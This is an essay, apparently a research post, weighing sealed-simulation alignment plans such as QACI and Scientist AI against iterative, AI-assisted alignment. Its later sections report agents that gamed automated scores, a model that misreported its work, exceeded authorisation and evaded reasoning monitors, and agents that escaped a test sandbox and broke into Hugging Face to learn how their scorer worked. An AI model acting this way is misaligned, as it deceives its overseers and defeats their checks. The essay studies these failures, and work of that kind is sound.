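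Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't have to start from nothing, because it could recognise that people are good at predicting one another and copy their methods, or simply ask them. The critic still objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could copy human reasoning. It was also unclear what the AI would ask, since nobody can translate a word like "torture" into the terms of the formula. Even the original recording might be little more useful than a hash to an AI with about as much computing power as an ordinary brain emulation needs.

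QACI is less exposed to this problem because its AI can connect the files in its goal with files on a real computer, and then with the person sitting at it. Leake and Persson also give the AI a lot of data about where it is running. But the AI still has to conclude that facts about a living person are evidence about a mathematical expression. Christiano had called that step the sketchy part of his own proposal, and an AI excellent at physics and programming might not draw that conclusion.

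Leake's main reply to the early-ignorance problem is that an AI which doesn't know its goal, but knows that a person's wishes will determine it, should act carefully. A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose the AI could act carelessly and kill everyone, or use slower methods that spare people but lose a fraction k of the value it could otherwise achieve. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the researchers would give a careless outcome a value of zero, and suppose that otherwise they wouldn't mind. The expected utilities are:

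careful: 1 − k
careless: 1 − p

The AI takes care whenever p, the probability that the researchers would object, is greater than k, the share of the value it gives up by taking care. If k is 1%, even a 5% suspicion is enough. This is encouraging, because the AI needs only a rough idea of human values. But an AI that hasn't connected its goal with people might put p at one in a million, or think the researchers are just as likely to want everyone dead, which would cancel out the reason for care. Taking care could also mean giving up much more. If sparing people meant a 30% chance that someone switched the AI off or that a rival AI defeated it, a 5% suspicion would no longer be enough.

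Care also covers only losses that the AI expects the researchers to mind. It might record everyone's brain, use their bodies and cities as raw material, and plan to restore them later, expecting the researchers to consider this harmless. Leake was fairly relaxed about something similar inside the simulation, suggesting that the many versions of the user could be saved on disk or recomputed later. People disagree deeply about whether copying makes up for death, and the AI would have to guess the answer long before the researchers had considered the question.

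The AI could also fail in the opposite way, by doing nothing. A supporter of QACI, who had at first doubted it but came to think it workable, expected the unknown goal to make the AI extremely cautious. The supporter worried that the AI might never act, because it could never be sure which actions would improve its score. Inaction would be harmless in itself, but the project would have used up its time without stopping anyone else's AI.

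In the 2012 discussion, one participant described a worse version, in which an AI spends all its resources working out its goal and never acts on it. It might consume the universe and produce nothing of value. Another thought that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That participant worried more that an AI starting with a realistic amount of computing power wouldn't manage to do anything at all.

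Leake agreed that an AI that became aligned only eventually could be a problem, and hoped that developers could check its early guesses before releasing it. They might ask whether it expects the user to object to various kinds of harm, and examine how it reached its answers. These checks would help if the AI were merely ignorant of what the user would object to. They would be less useful if it had acquired the wrong goal in training, since it could give the right answers in order to be released.

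Christiano himself responded by changing the definition. In his newer version, the AI's goal depends on how ordinary people will behave and which futures its actions could bring about, which it should be able to work out early. The people who judge those futures live in the real world under the AI's protection, and each hands the decision to a slightly later person who has had more time to think. The AI no longer has to imagine a lone researcher with an infinite computer. The same critic replied that a long enough series of these steps might still lead to people in unlikely and unfamiliar worlds, and that the AI would have no reason to know much about those people.

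Christiano hoped to keep those people very similar to the ones who will actually exist, but he saw another difficulty. As they become wiser, they may realise that something went wrong in their past. If they report it, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a motive to keep quiet. For this reason, he didn't think the strong form of the idea could work. The newer version also gives up most of what made the simulation attractive, because its people need real time and real protection while they think.

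### Goals that work only in theory

Even an AI that understood what kind of thing P was might be unable to predict it with any realistic amount of computation. A researcher who had proposed a rival way of learning human values put this to Christiano in terms of complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The theory normally counts a method as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n. A method that takes this many steps therefore qualifies:

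n² + C

C can be arbitrarily large. If it is greater than the number of steps that all the computers in the universe could ever perform, the method is useless in practice even though it is efficient in theory. The researcher argued that Christiano's goal has such a constant, because the AI has to deal with the entire simulation before it can evaluate anything the researchers decide. An AI with this goal might in theory be able to improve itself without limit but take an impossibly long time to become useful.

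The size of the problem depends on whether the AI can find a shortcut. Suppose the simulation takes T steps. In the best case, there would be a general prediction method whose number of steps depends on the logarithm of T, which is roughly the number of digits in T. If T is 10^30, its base-2 logarithm is about 100, so a method whose running time grew as the cube of the logarithm would need only about a million steps. The researcher thought such a method was unlikely to exist for arbitrary programs. Many specific programs have structure that makes their results predictable, but Christiano's simulation didn't seem to have any that the AI could use.

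Christiano replied that people do pursue goals they can't calculate. Someone can sincerely try to bring about whatever a very long and careful process of reflection would recommend, even with no hope of carrying out that reflection. They can still be perfectly competent at staying alive and gathering resources. He thought this was good enough for alignment, because the AI needs to be highly skilled only at those practical tasks. The researcher answered that people are good at judging mathematical claims only when a short proof or disproof exists, and that no short proof is likely to settle what centuries of thought would conclude.

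I find neither side's argument decisive about whether such an AI could exist, but Christiano's reply makes the early-ignorance problem more pressing.

The kind of AI he describes would be expert at gathering resources while it still understood little about what they were for.

### Orthogonal's answer to "too late"

The bootstrapping objection ends with the claim that the plan comes too late, and Orthogonal largely agrees. Orthogonal considers the objection that someone will build a dangerous AI before anyone finishes this new kind. It replies that existing AI could help with the design work, and that large AI companies might agree to merge and help complete the AI once the design is ready. Even so, it concedes, "yes, we still mostly die." It doesn't expect to save more than half of possible futures, and perhaps not even a tenth, but it claims that most of the futures that go well will do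 so because of this plan.

That claim is about the plan's share of a small total chance of survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity's chance of survival is 3% without the plan and 8% with it. The plan would then fail in at least 92% of futures but still provide five-eighths of humanity's chance of survival. Someone who accepts those numbers should support it. But a figure as low as 3% depends on Orthogonal's belief that nobody can make AI of the current kind safe, because any such system powerful enough to save the world would kill everyone before its developers could align it. For someone who puts the chance of survival without the plan at 50%, five more percentage points would be a modest gain, and could easily disappear if the work drew good researchers away from other approaches.

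Orthogonal also expected governments to delay AI by a few years at most. In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of the organisation's founding, Leake wrote that if AI companies held back their systems, Orthogonal intended to do the research that the delay was meant to allow.

The programme's current status is unclear. In March 2026, Leake's forum profile still listed Leake as co-founder and head of research, and a donation page with Leake's founding text was still online. By April, the newest posts listed under the name carado dealt with malign priors, a race between two AI companies, and the engineering problems that will decide the future. Their summaries didn't mention QACI. The founding announcement had called unlisted posts a reasonable default, to avoid spreading ideas that might speed up dangerous AI. The lack of public results is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be for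 most research groups. But the published mathematics doesn't provide the hardest component, an AI that takes a formal goal and pursues it, and someone else would still have to invent it.

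## Whether an AI able to simulate researchers must be dangerous

Premise 2 of the bootstrapping objection is that any system able to run or faithfully approximate a sealed simulation is transformative AI, or that its makers could build transformative AI with the same means. Anyone who uses a formal goal must accept this premise, because the goal needs a superintelligent agent to pursue it. The premise is disputable for brain emulations and learned predictors.

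A powerful system can do harm in three ways. It may pursue aims of its own, its owner may misuse it, or other people may copy the method and use it carelessly. Only the first calls for alignment research, which the simulated researchers are supposed to provide. The main protections against misuse and copying are law, outside supervision and good security, and people can work on those without waiting for a textbook from the simulation.

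### Three dangers on three routes

| Route | The system has aims of its own | Its owner misuses it | Others copy the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | No, but the people inside do | Serious | Serious, but slow to spread |
| Learned predictor | Perhaps avoidable, unproven | Serious | Serious, and quick to spread |
| Formal goal | Yes, by design | Possible before launch | Severe until launch |

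At every step, a program that runs an emulation reads the state of each simulated neuron, calculates the next state from fixed equations and stores the result. It never compares possible futures and picks one, so, like a weather model, it has no aims.

The emulated people do have aims, and the textbook is their only way to affect the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which predicted people might find evidence that they are in a simulation and try to influence the world outside it. Emulated volunteers would know they were in a simulation from the start. If they grew to resent their confinement, they could write a textbook that led its readers to build machines loyal to the people inside the simulation. That would be a serious betrayal, but the danger comes from trusting people, and choosing the volunteers well reduces it.

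Whether a predictor has aims depends on how its developers train it, and the evidence that one can have no goals is discussed below. An AI with a formal goal has an aim, but it may not be the one its makers wrote down. It is also unclear whether uncertainty about the details would make the AI careful early on.

The owner of an emulation can break the seal and assign other work. Fifty researchers at 1,000 times real speed do 50,000 researcher-years of work in a year. They could finish a three-year project to design malicious software in about 26 hours if it needed only thought and computing. If an emulated researcher refused, the owner could restore an earlier copy and try again with a more convincing story. A predictor's owner doesn't need a story, because the user can describe researchers who are happy to help. An AI with a formal goal would be harder to misuse after launch, since Orthogonal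 intends it to leave human control. But someone could substitute another person's files or a different formula before launch, and nobody could correct the change later.

A predictor would be the easiest to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. One brain emulated at the simplified-neuron level would take up 8,000 terabytes and need 74 days, which gives a security team some chance of noticing. The knowledge gained in building emulations may spread more easily than the files. The most dangerous thing to leak would be a method for giving a superintelligent AI a formal goal, because it would work equally well with a formula describing the wealth of the AI's owner. If Orthogonal's AI took over as planned, nobody could use a copied method afterwards, so the danger is limited to the time between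 the method's discovery and the AI's launch.

### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, leads work on a design called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They think a very intelligent system without goals could avoid most of the risk of people losing control of it. They count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They think a language model trained only to match human text has no such preference, but developers usually add goals afterwards by rewarding responses that people like.

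The design has three parts:

1. Software labels the training data so that the model can tell a fact from somebody's statement. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The record shows only that the company made the statement, and the model has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.
2. Developers train a predictor on a fixed set of these records. Its score never depends on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after publication might learn to publish election forecasts that come true because voters read them, and fixed data remove that reward.
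3. Before releasing an answer, separate software asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the software withholds the answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor this way. In simplified notation, their result is:

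probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on both R and C being small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many errors in the same direction. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. A single mistaken belief about what harms people,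 or a hidden aim, could produce thousands of errors, which would then be far from independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such patterns should still be rare, and that nothing in training without rewards for consequences would favour them. That is plausible, but they concede that nobody can calculate either number in practice.

Some researchers suspect that any excellent predictor must have goals, because predicting well requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions must serve some purpose. But that purpose could be as limited as reducing the error on the current question, with no preference about the world. In Scientist AI, one component suggests statements that might help to answer a question, and the predictor gives each a probability, so people could read at least part of the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues admit that a model might also hold beliefs it can't put into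 words, and that a hidden aim could survive in them.

Their argument is the best available reason to think that an AI could be powerful without wanting anything. The proposed design sets out requirements, but it still lacks a finished method for labelling the data and experiments on a trained system.

It also suits a sealed simulation less well than it first appears. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder, but a simulated researcher needs notes from previous years to continue their work, so the simulation has to restore that memory. Those notes also come from predicted people, who have goals even if the predictor has none. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about predicting a hostile AI. They imagine a human researcher trying their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even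 though the researcher has only human abilities and may mean no harm.

### From predictor to agent and workforce

Turning a good predictor into an agent takes little work. Bengio and colleagues described the method themselves in 2025. A program prompts the predictor for what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Developers already build agents from language models in much this way. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but they say technical measures can't be enough without laws and treaties.

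The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues covers only a predictor that becomes misaligned by itself. It leaves out deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. A thousand predicted colleagues who read one another's notes would be very close to that last case. The limit on each answer also does not control the answers' combined effect. If each of 10,000 answers raises the odds of a disaster by only 0.1%, and the effects multiply, the odds grow by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. Odds of one in a billion would become about one in 45,000. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check or assume that the whole series of answers is safe.

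Even a simulation that never became an agent would give its owner an enormous workforce. Under the less favourable assumptions in the earlier estimate, Colossus 2 could produce a million predicted researcher-years in three weeks. If it ran all year, it would produce about 17 million, probably more than all human researchers produce in that time. Fifty emulations are a much smaller workforce, but they would be fast enough to finish years of theoretical work before a rival knew they had started. If the work were good, either group could design weapons or train ordinary AI agents.

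Premise 2 fails if "dangerous" means that the system has aims of its own, because the program that runs an emulation has none. But transformative AI is defined by how much a system could change the world and how much harm its misuse could cause. By that standard, the premise holds for nearly any system that could do centuries of good research.

This weakens the plan less than the objection suggests. According to premise 3, the danger is transformative AI that nobody can yet make safe. If the remaining danger comes from owners and thieves, making the system safe means controlling who can use it, which doesn't require the simulated researchers' textbook. An emulation project could let several governments supervise the machine and require their joint consent to any change of task. Such arrangements would be hard to set up for such a valuable machine, but the plan would no longer depend on its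 own result.

### The claim that a safe system makes the plan unnecessary

The objection's last step is that if the outer AI is already safe, nobody needs the plan. The critic of Leake's insulated goal-program made this argument about human imitations, preferring to have many copies of one imitation judge an AI's actions directly. Alignment researchers call this arrangement HCH, a tree of copies in which each copy can answer a question by passing parts of it to further copies.

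This is a strong argument against Leake's version, but HCH also uses simulated researchers. It doesn't place them inside a superintelligence, but it still needs copies whose judgement people can trust. It also assumes that problems divide into parts that a copy can handle in a short time. If alignment needs decades of serial research, a tree of people who each work for an afternoon may never solve it, while a community with a long shared history might. The critic's argument therefore shows that a sound imitation has better uses than the one Leake proposed, but not whether a long simulation is one of them.

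The argument about timing comes from a discussion of QACI, Leake's plan to define an AI's goal through a person's files. Leake asked how someone with an AI that pursued a chosen goal would use it to save the world. A reader replied that by the time anyone can build such a superintelligence, the world will probably have ended. If it hasn't, research on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) will probably have produced better options. The reader thought people should work out the goal outside a simulation, and would consider simulating researchers only if time were running out.

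Leake's question has some merit, because knowing how to give an AI a goal is different from knowing which goal to give it, and the simulation is meant to work out the goal. Still, the reader's prediction seems more likely than not to be right. Developers who could reliably make a superintelligence pursue an abstract formula could probably also make it do one limited task and stop. They could then repeat this with larger tasks, and would have little reason to risk everything on a formula.

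Scientist AI raises the same difficulty for predictors. If it worked, a user could ask it directly how likely a proposed alignment method was to succeed, instead of asking what researchers would write about the method after 500 years. Its designers list helping to build safe superintelligence among its uses. The simulation would then be worth running only for questions where the predictor's direct answers were poor but its predictions of what researchers would write were good.

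### Safe enough for one job

The weak point of the "no longer needed" argument is that it treats safety as a single threshold. A system may be safe for one narrow, checkable job long before anyone would trust it with general power. If that job is alignment research, there is a period when the system is good enough to help but not yet safe enough to make the help unnecessary.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that AI trained to imitate people probably can't compete with other methods in the long run, but might be a "stepping stone" if it can assist with other alignment research. Using AI this way wouldn't solve the alignment problem. In the terms of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, people who haven't built superintelligent agents are avoiding the problem, and they must either keep such agents from ever being built or eventually learn to handle them.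 An AI that can simulate researchers without being dangerous is useful if it helps people learn to handle such agents before avoidance fails.

An emulation program only has to run the model correctly. It is simple enough for several teams to write versions independently and compare the results, which requires no theory of alignment. The hard part is trusting the emulated people and the machine's owner for centuries. For predictors, the length of the prediction matters most.

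### A predictor trusted for a month but not for centuries

Suppose a laboratory wants to use a predictive model to continue the work of one alignment researcher. It tests the model on 300 separate months of her research that the model has never seen. For each month, the laboratory gives the model her notes up to the first of the month, and the model predicts the rest of the month's work. Experts compare the prediction with what she did, looking for serious errors, wrong conclusions and signs of manipulation. They find no serious fault in any of the 300 predictions.

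By a standard statistical rule, one can be 95% confident after n trials without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 1% a month. If the laboratory uses the model for one month at a time and has the researcher read every result, a 1% chance of a serious fault may be acceptable.

At a failure rate of 1% a month, a serious fault would be practically certain over five hundred years, or 6,000 months. The true rate might be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it. For a 90% chance of avoiding a serious fault over that period, the monthly rate would have to be below about one in 57,000. Showing that would take roughly 171,000 faultless trials, each comparing a prediction with a month of a researcher's real work. The tests would therefore require about 14,000 years of human research, 28 times as much as the simulation was supposed to produce.

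Some of the trials could use old research that the model had never seen. A simulated community might also catch its own errors, so a fault in one month need not ruin the rest. But the calculation doesn't account for a larger problem, that every trial comes from the real world of the past few years. After three simulated centuries, the researchers would have new concepts and a new culture, and success in today's conditions is weak evidence that the model would still simulate them accurately.

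Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, explain that long spans are hard for any imitator because one mistake can lead to completely different events, which the imitator has no experience of. They propose a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the person it imitates might take, and uses the leftover probability to ask that person what to do. Suppose it is imitating a researcher, and estimates a 60–70% chance that she would try a proof next and a 20–30% chance that she would run an experiment. It tries the proof 60% of the time, runs the experiment 20% of the time, and asks her the remaining 20%. As it learns, it soon needs to ask much less often. The method suits predictions of a month, because the researcher is there to answer, but in year 300 of a sealed simulation it has nobody to ask, since no real person has lived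 through the previous 299 years.

To show that a system lies in the gap, a laboratory would need evidence that it is useful, that it is safe for the job, and that its safety doesn't extend much further. Usefulness is the easiest to test. Experts could read a month of research from the model and a month from the researcher, without being told which is which, and judge how much each would have helped them.

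Good test scores aren't enough to show that the model is safe for the job, because a model with hidden aims could behave well whenever it recognised a test. The laboratory should let outsiders inspect the training records for any reward that depended on the effects of the model's answers. It could also train many copies from different starting points and have hostile testers search for dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest such a search to test their own theory, and warn that it can disprove the theory but can't certify that a predictor is safe. The model should become less confident, or decline to answer, when testers ask it about unfamiliar subjects. The laboratory also has to show that users can't connect the model to tools or run it in an agent loop, and that nobody can easily steal it.

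To find how far ahead the model can safely predict, the laboratory could have it predict twelve months of a researcher's work twice, once with the researcher correcting it each month and once without. If only the uncorrected version makes serious errors by the sixth month, the model is reliable over short spans but not long ones, and the laboratory knows roughly how far to trust it. If both versions do equally well, the laboratory can try longer spans. Hubinger and colleagues think people could probably extend a reliable short-range predictor step by step. But testing a ten-year prediction of future work takes ten years, and testing on past work means training a model without the most recent decade of data.

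A laboratory that predicts no more than a month of research at a time must also unseal the simulation, and it loses most of the speed as a result. If the researcher needs one working day to check each predicted month of about 21 working days, her research can go at most 21 times faster than before. Five hundred years of work would then take her about 24 years.

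## How feasible sealed simulation is beside iterative alignment

A laboratory is already close to iterative alignment if a researcher checks each predicted month before the model continues. In iterative alignment, developers train a model, test it, correct the failures they find, and use the improved model to help with the next one. At each step they only have to align a model somewhat more capable than the one helping them, rather than align a superintelligence in one leap.

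### What each turn of the loop needs

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a version of the loop. People and copies of one AI, Agent N, look for ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, and Agent N+1 then helps to assess Agent N+2.

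Early turns require little of the AI. The agents write code, run experiments, watch other models' outputs and try to improve scores that people have chosen, while people decide what the results mean. In later turns, agents invent their own measures and assemble the safety assessments, and people act more like a research funder that reads the reports. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. An agent that good is almost certainly transformative AI, and by then much of the evidence that it is safe comes from the previous agent.

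So the loop has a bootstrapping problem too. Agent 0 must not be scheming, and each later agent must be trustworthy before it can be relied on to assess the next. The problem is milder than the simulation's because people can check Agent 0's work themselves, and Agent 0 only has to help with Agent 1. But the risk of a mistake grows with each generation. If each assessment had an independent 3% chance of passing a scheming agent, the chance of avoiding that mistake for ten generations would be 0.97^10, or about 74%. One such mistake could make the loop fail, because the scheming agent would then help assess its successor.

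### What agents have achieved on measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the correcting step on ten failures that people already know how to measure, including deception, privacy violations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities.

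The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. This discourages methods that suit only one test.

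For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the fixes were far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

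Another experiment came closer to a full round of iterative alignment. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of automated audit on which Sonnet had been trying to improve results.

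Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, made the final judgement on each suspicious attempt, so the count leaves out any cheating that Claude couldn't recognise.

Anthropic did all of this research itself, mostly using its own models. The paper's title, which limits the success to well-characterized failures, fits the evidence better than the broader title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

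### Research without a score to maximise

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a much less defined task. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional GPU credit. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

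The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

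Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and the study came mainly from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, not from a company reporting on its own product.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a result between these two. The company announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.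 These figures come from OpenAI itself, which used an AI classifier to identify the successful tasks.

Findings appear to conflict on how much the agents need people's ideas. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs without one. Yet *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role, particularly at the ideas stage. This may be because the second study was about creating benchmarks, whereas Chen's agents received ready-made ones.

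People therefore seem to matter most in choosing what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to become good at running alignment experiments well before it becomes good at conceptual research, because nobody has a reliable signal of progress in conceptual research. He groups the design of alignment measures with conceptual research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) says it is hard, for example, to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. The loop depends on answering that question correctly at every turn.

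### A failed test and a second attempt

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its alignment test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, including by giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

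The loop worked as it should here, since people found the fault, held the model back and looked for the cause. But the case is also a warning about the plan's central assumption, because the newer model was more capable and less trustworthy than the one before, and so would have been a worse assistant for the next turn.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

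The quoted comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't measure how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI corrected. The commentary also argues that similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That seems right, especially for a model that recognises more of its tests.

### Failures that tests miss

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the program scoring them worked. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), an Anthropic checkpoint later showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulation of that attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment in it. A more specific test revealed the problem, but people could design it only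 because the real attack had already happened.

Bowkis and colleagues think such gaps are unavoidable, because developers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI. Experts can easily get that judgement wrong without finding out.

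Training can make the mistakes harder to find. If developers reward agents for research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that human researchers wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Combining the evidence is a separate difficulty. Suppose that ten papers each support the claim that a new agent isn't scheming, and that each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about one in 59,000, since 3^10 is 59,049. But now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the papers would look equally reassuring either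 way. Then:

probability of scheming ≈ 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

The risk is now about one in eleven, even though no individual paper contains an error. An eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly reduce the risk.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Scientists often hold false beliefs for a long time before correcting them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely assumed carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. That mistake put nobody in danger, but if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable agent is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and by then it may be too late to switch the agent off.

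Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2012 definition of a formal goal, is also worried about the current approach. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he calls the available fixes "promising but partial" and says people may need to slow down or stop development on its present course. Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures says that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Christiano now leads a research centre that is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, but the project uses ordinary researchers working in real time, not a sealed simulation.

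The most obvious reply from defenders of iteration is that serious failures have given warning so far. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently write down what they intend or do something openly deceptive. GPT-6.2's improved ability to evade monitoring makes this less reassuring, but developers still have time to use the warnings they get.

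Many possible failures also fall between those caught in testing and those that end human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped their test environment, yet people stopped them. OpenAI then shut down the service that its training runs used, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. As long as failures of this kind come before irrecoverable ones, developers can use them to improve later iterations. But they become harder to survive as the agents improve, and nobody knows how many more there will be before one is fatal.

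A third reply is that researchers can measure how often they miss errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give agents questions whose answers experts can judge but ordinary reviewers can't, and test which methods help the reviewers judge correctly. If reviewers found 95 of 100 planted errors, developers would have a rough idea of how far to trust them. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so reviewers could miss a larger share of the natural ones.

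None of these replies shows that the loop will work all the way to superintelligence. But the argument about irreversible errors also applies to the sealed simulation. Someone would eventually have to build a superintelligence from the textbook, and that would be the first real-world use of its methods. The simulated researchers would have thought about the problem for much longer, while the people using the loop would have far more experience with systems almost as capable.

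### Whether alignment can be studied apart from the AI

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, argued that this experience is indispensable. He was criticizing a plan to pause AI development at a high level of capability, have the existing AI research alignment, and only then continue. He doubted that a pause for such research would achieve much, because he thought nobody would discover anything deep without contact with the systems concerned. He compared alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers find particular faults, such as metal fatigue, and introduce inspections that prevent them, often before anyone has died. They don't work out in advance how to prevent crashes in hypothetical craft such as flying saucers. He expected the same methods to work for AI.

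A critic asked whether those methods would work on Decker. In the critic's story, Decker falls into Hell and becomes the slave of demons who are physically strong but think very slowly. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them all superhuman strength. They aren't worried about a revolt, since beatings have solved every problem so far. But Decker obeyed only because resistance was hopeless, so his good record is weak evidence of what the copies will do once they are stronger than the demons.

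The critic then pointed to the Hugging Face attack. More than a thousand agents had shared a message board, worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their problems, and looked for ways to hide this from the scoring program. Aircraft in a wind tunnel don't conspire to mislead the engineers, so engineers who patch a wing don't have to wonder whether it has only learned to hide the crack.

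This seems a convincing answer to the claim that patching is enough, but it doesn't address Decker's other claim, that researchers need contact with the systems they are trying to align. The critic's own best evidence comes from an incident involving real AI, from which researchers learned more about how agents cooperate and cheat than they would probably have worked out in advance.

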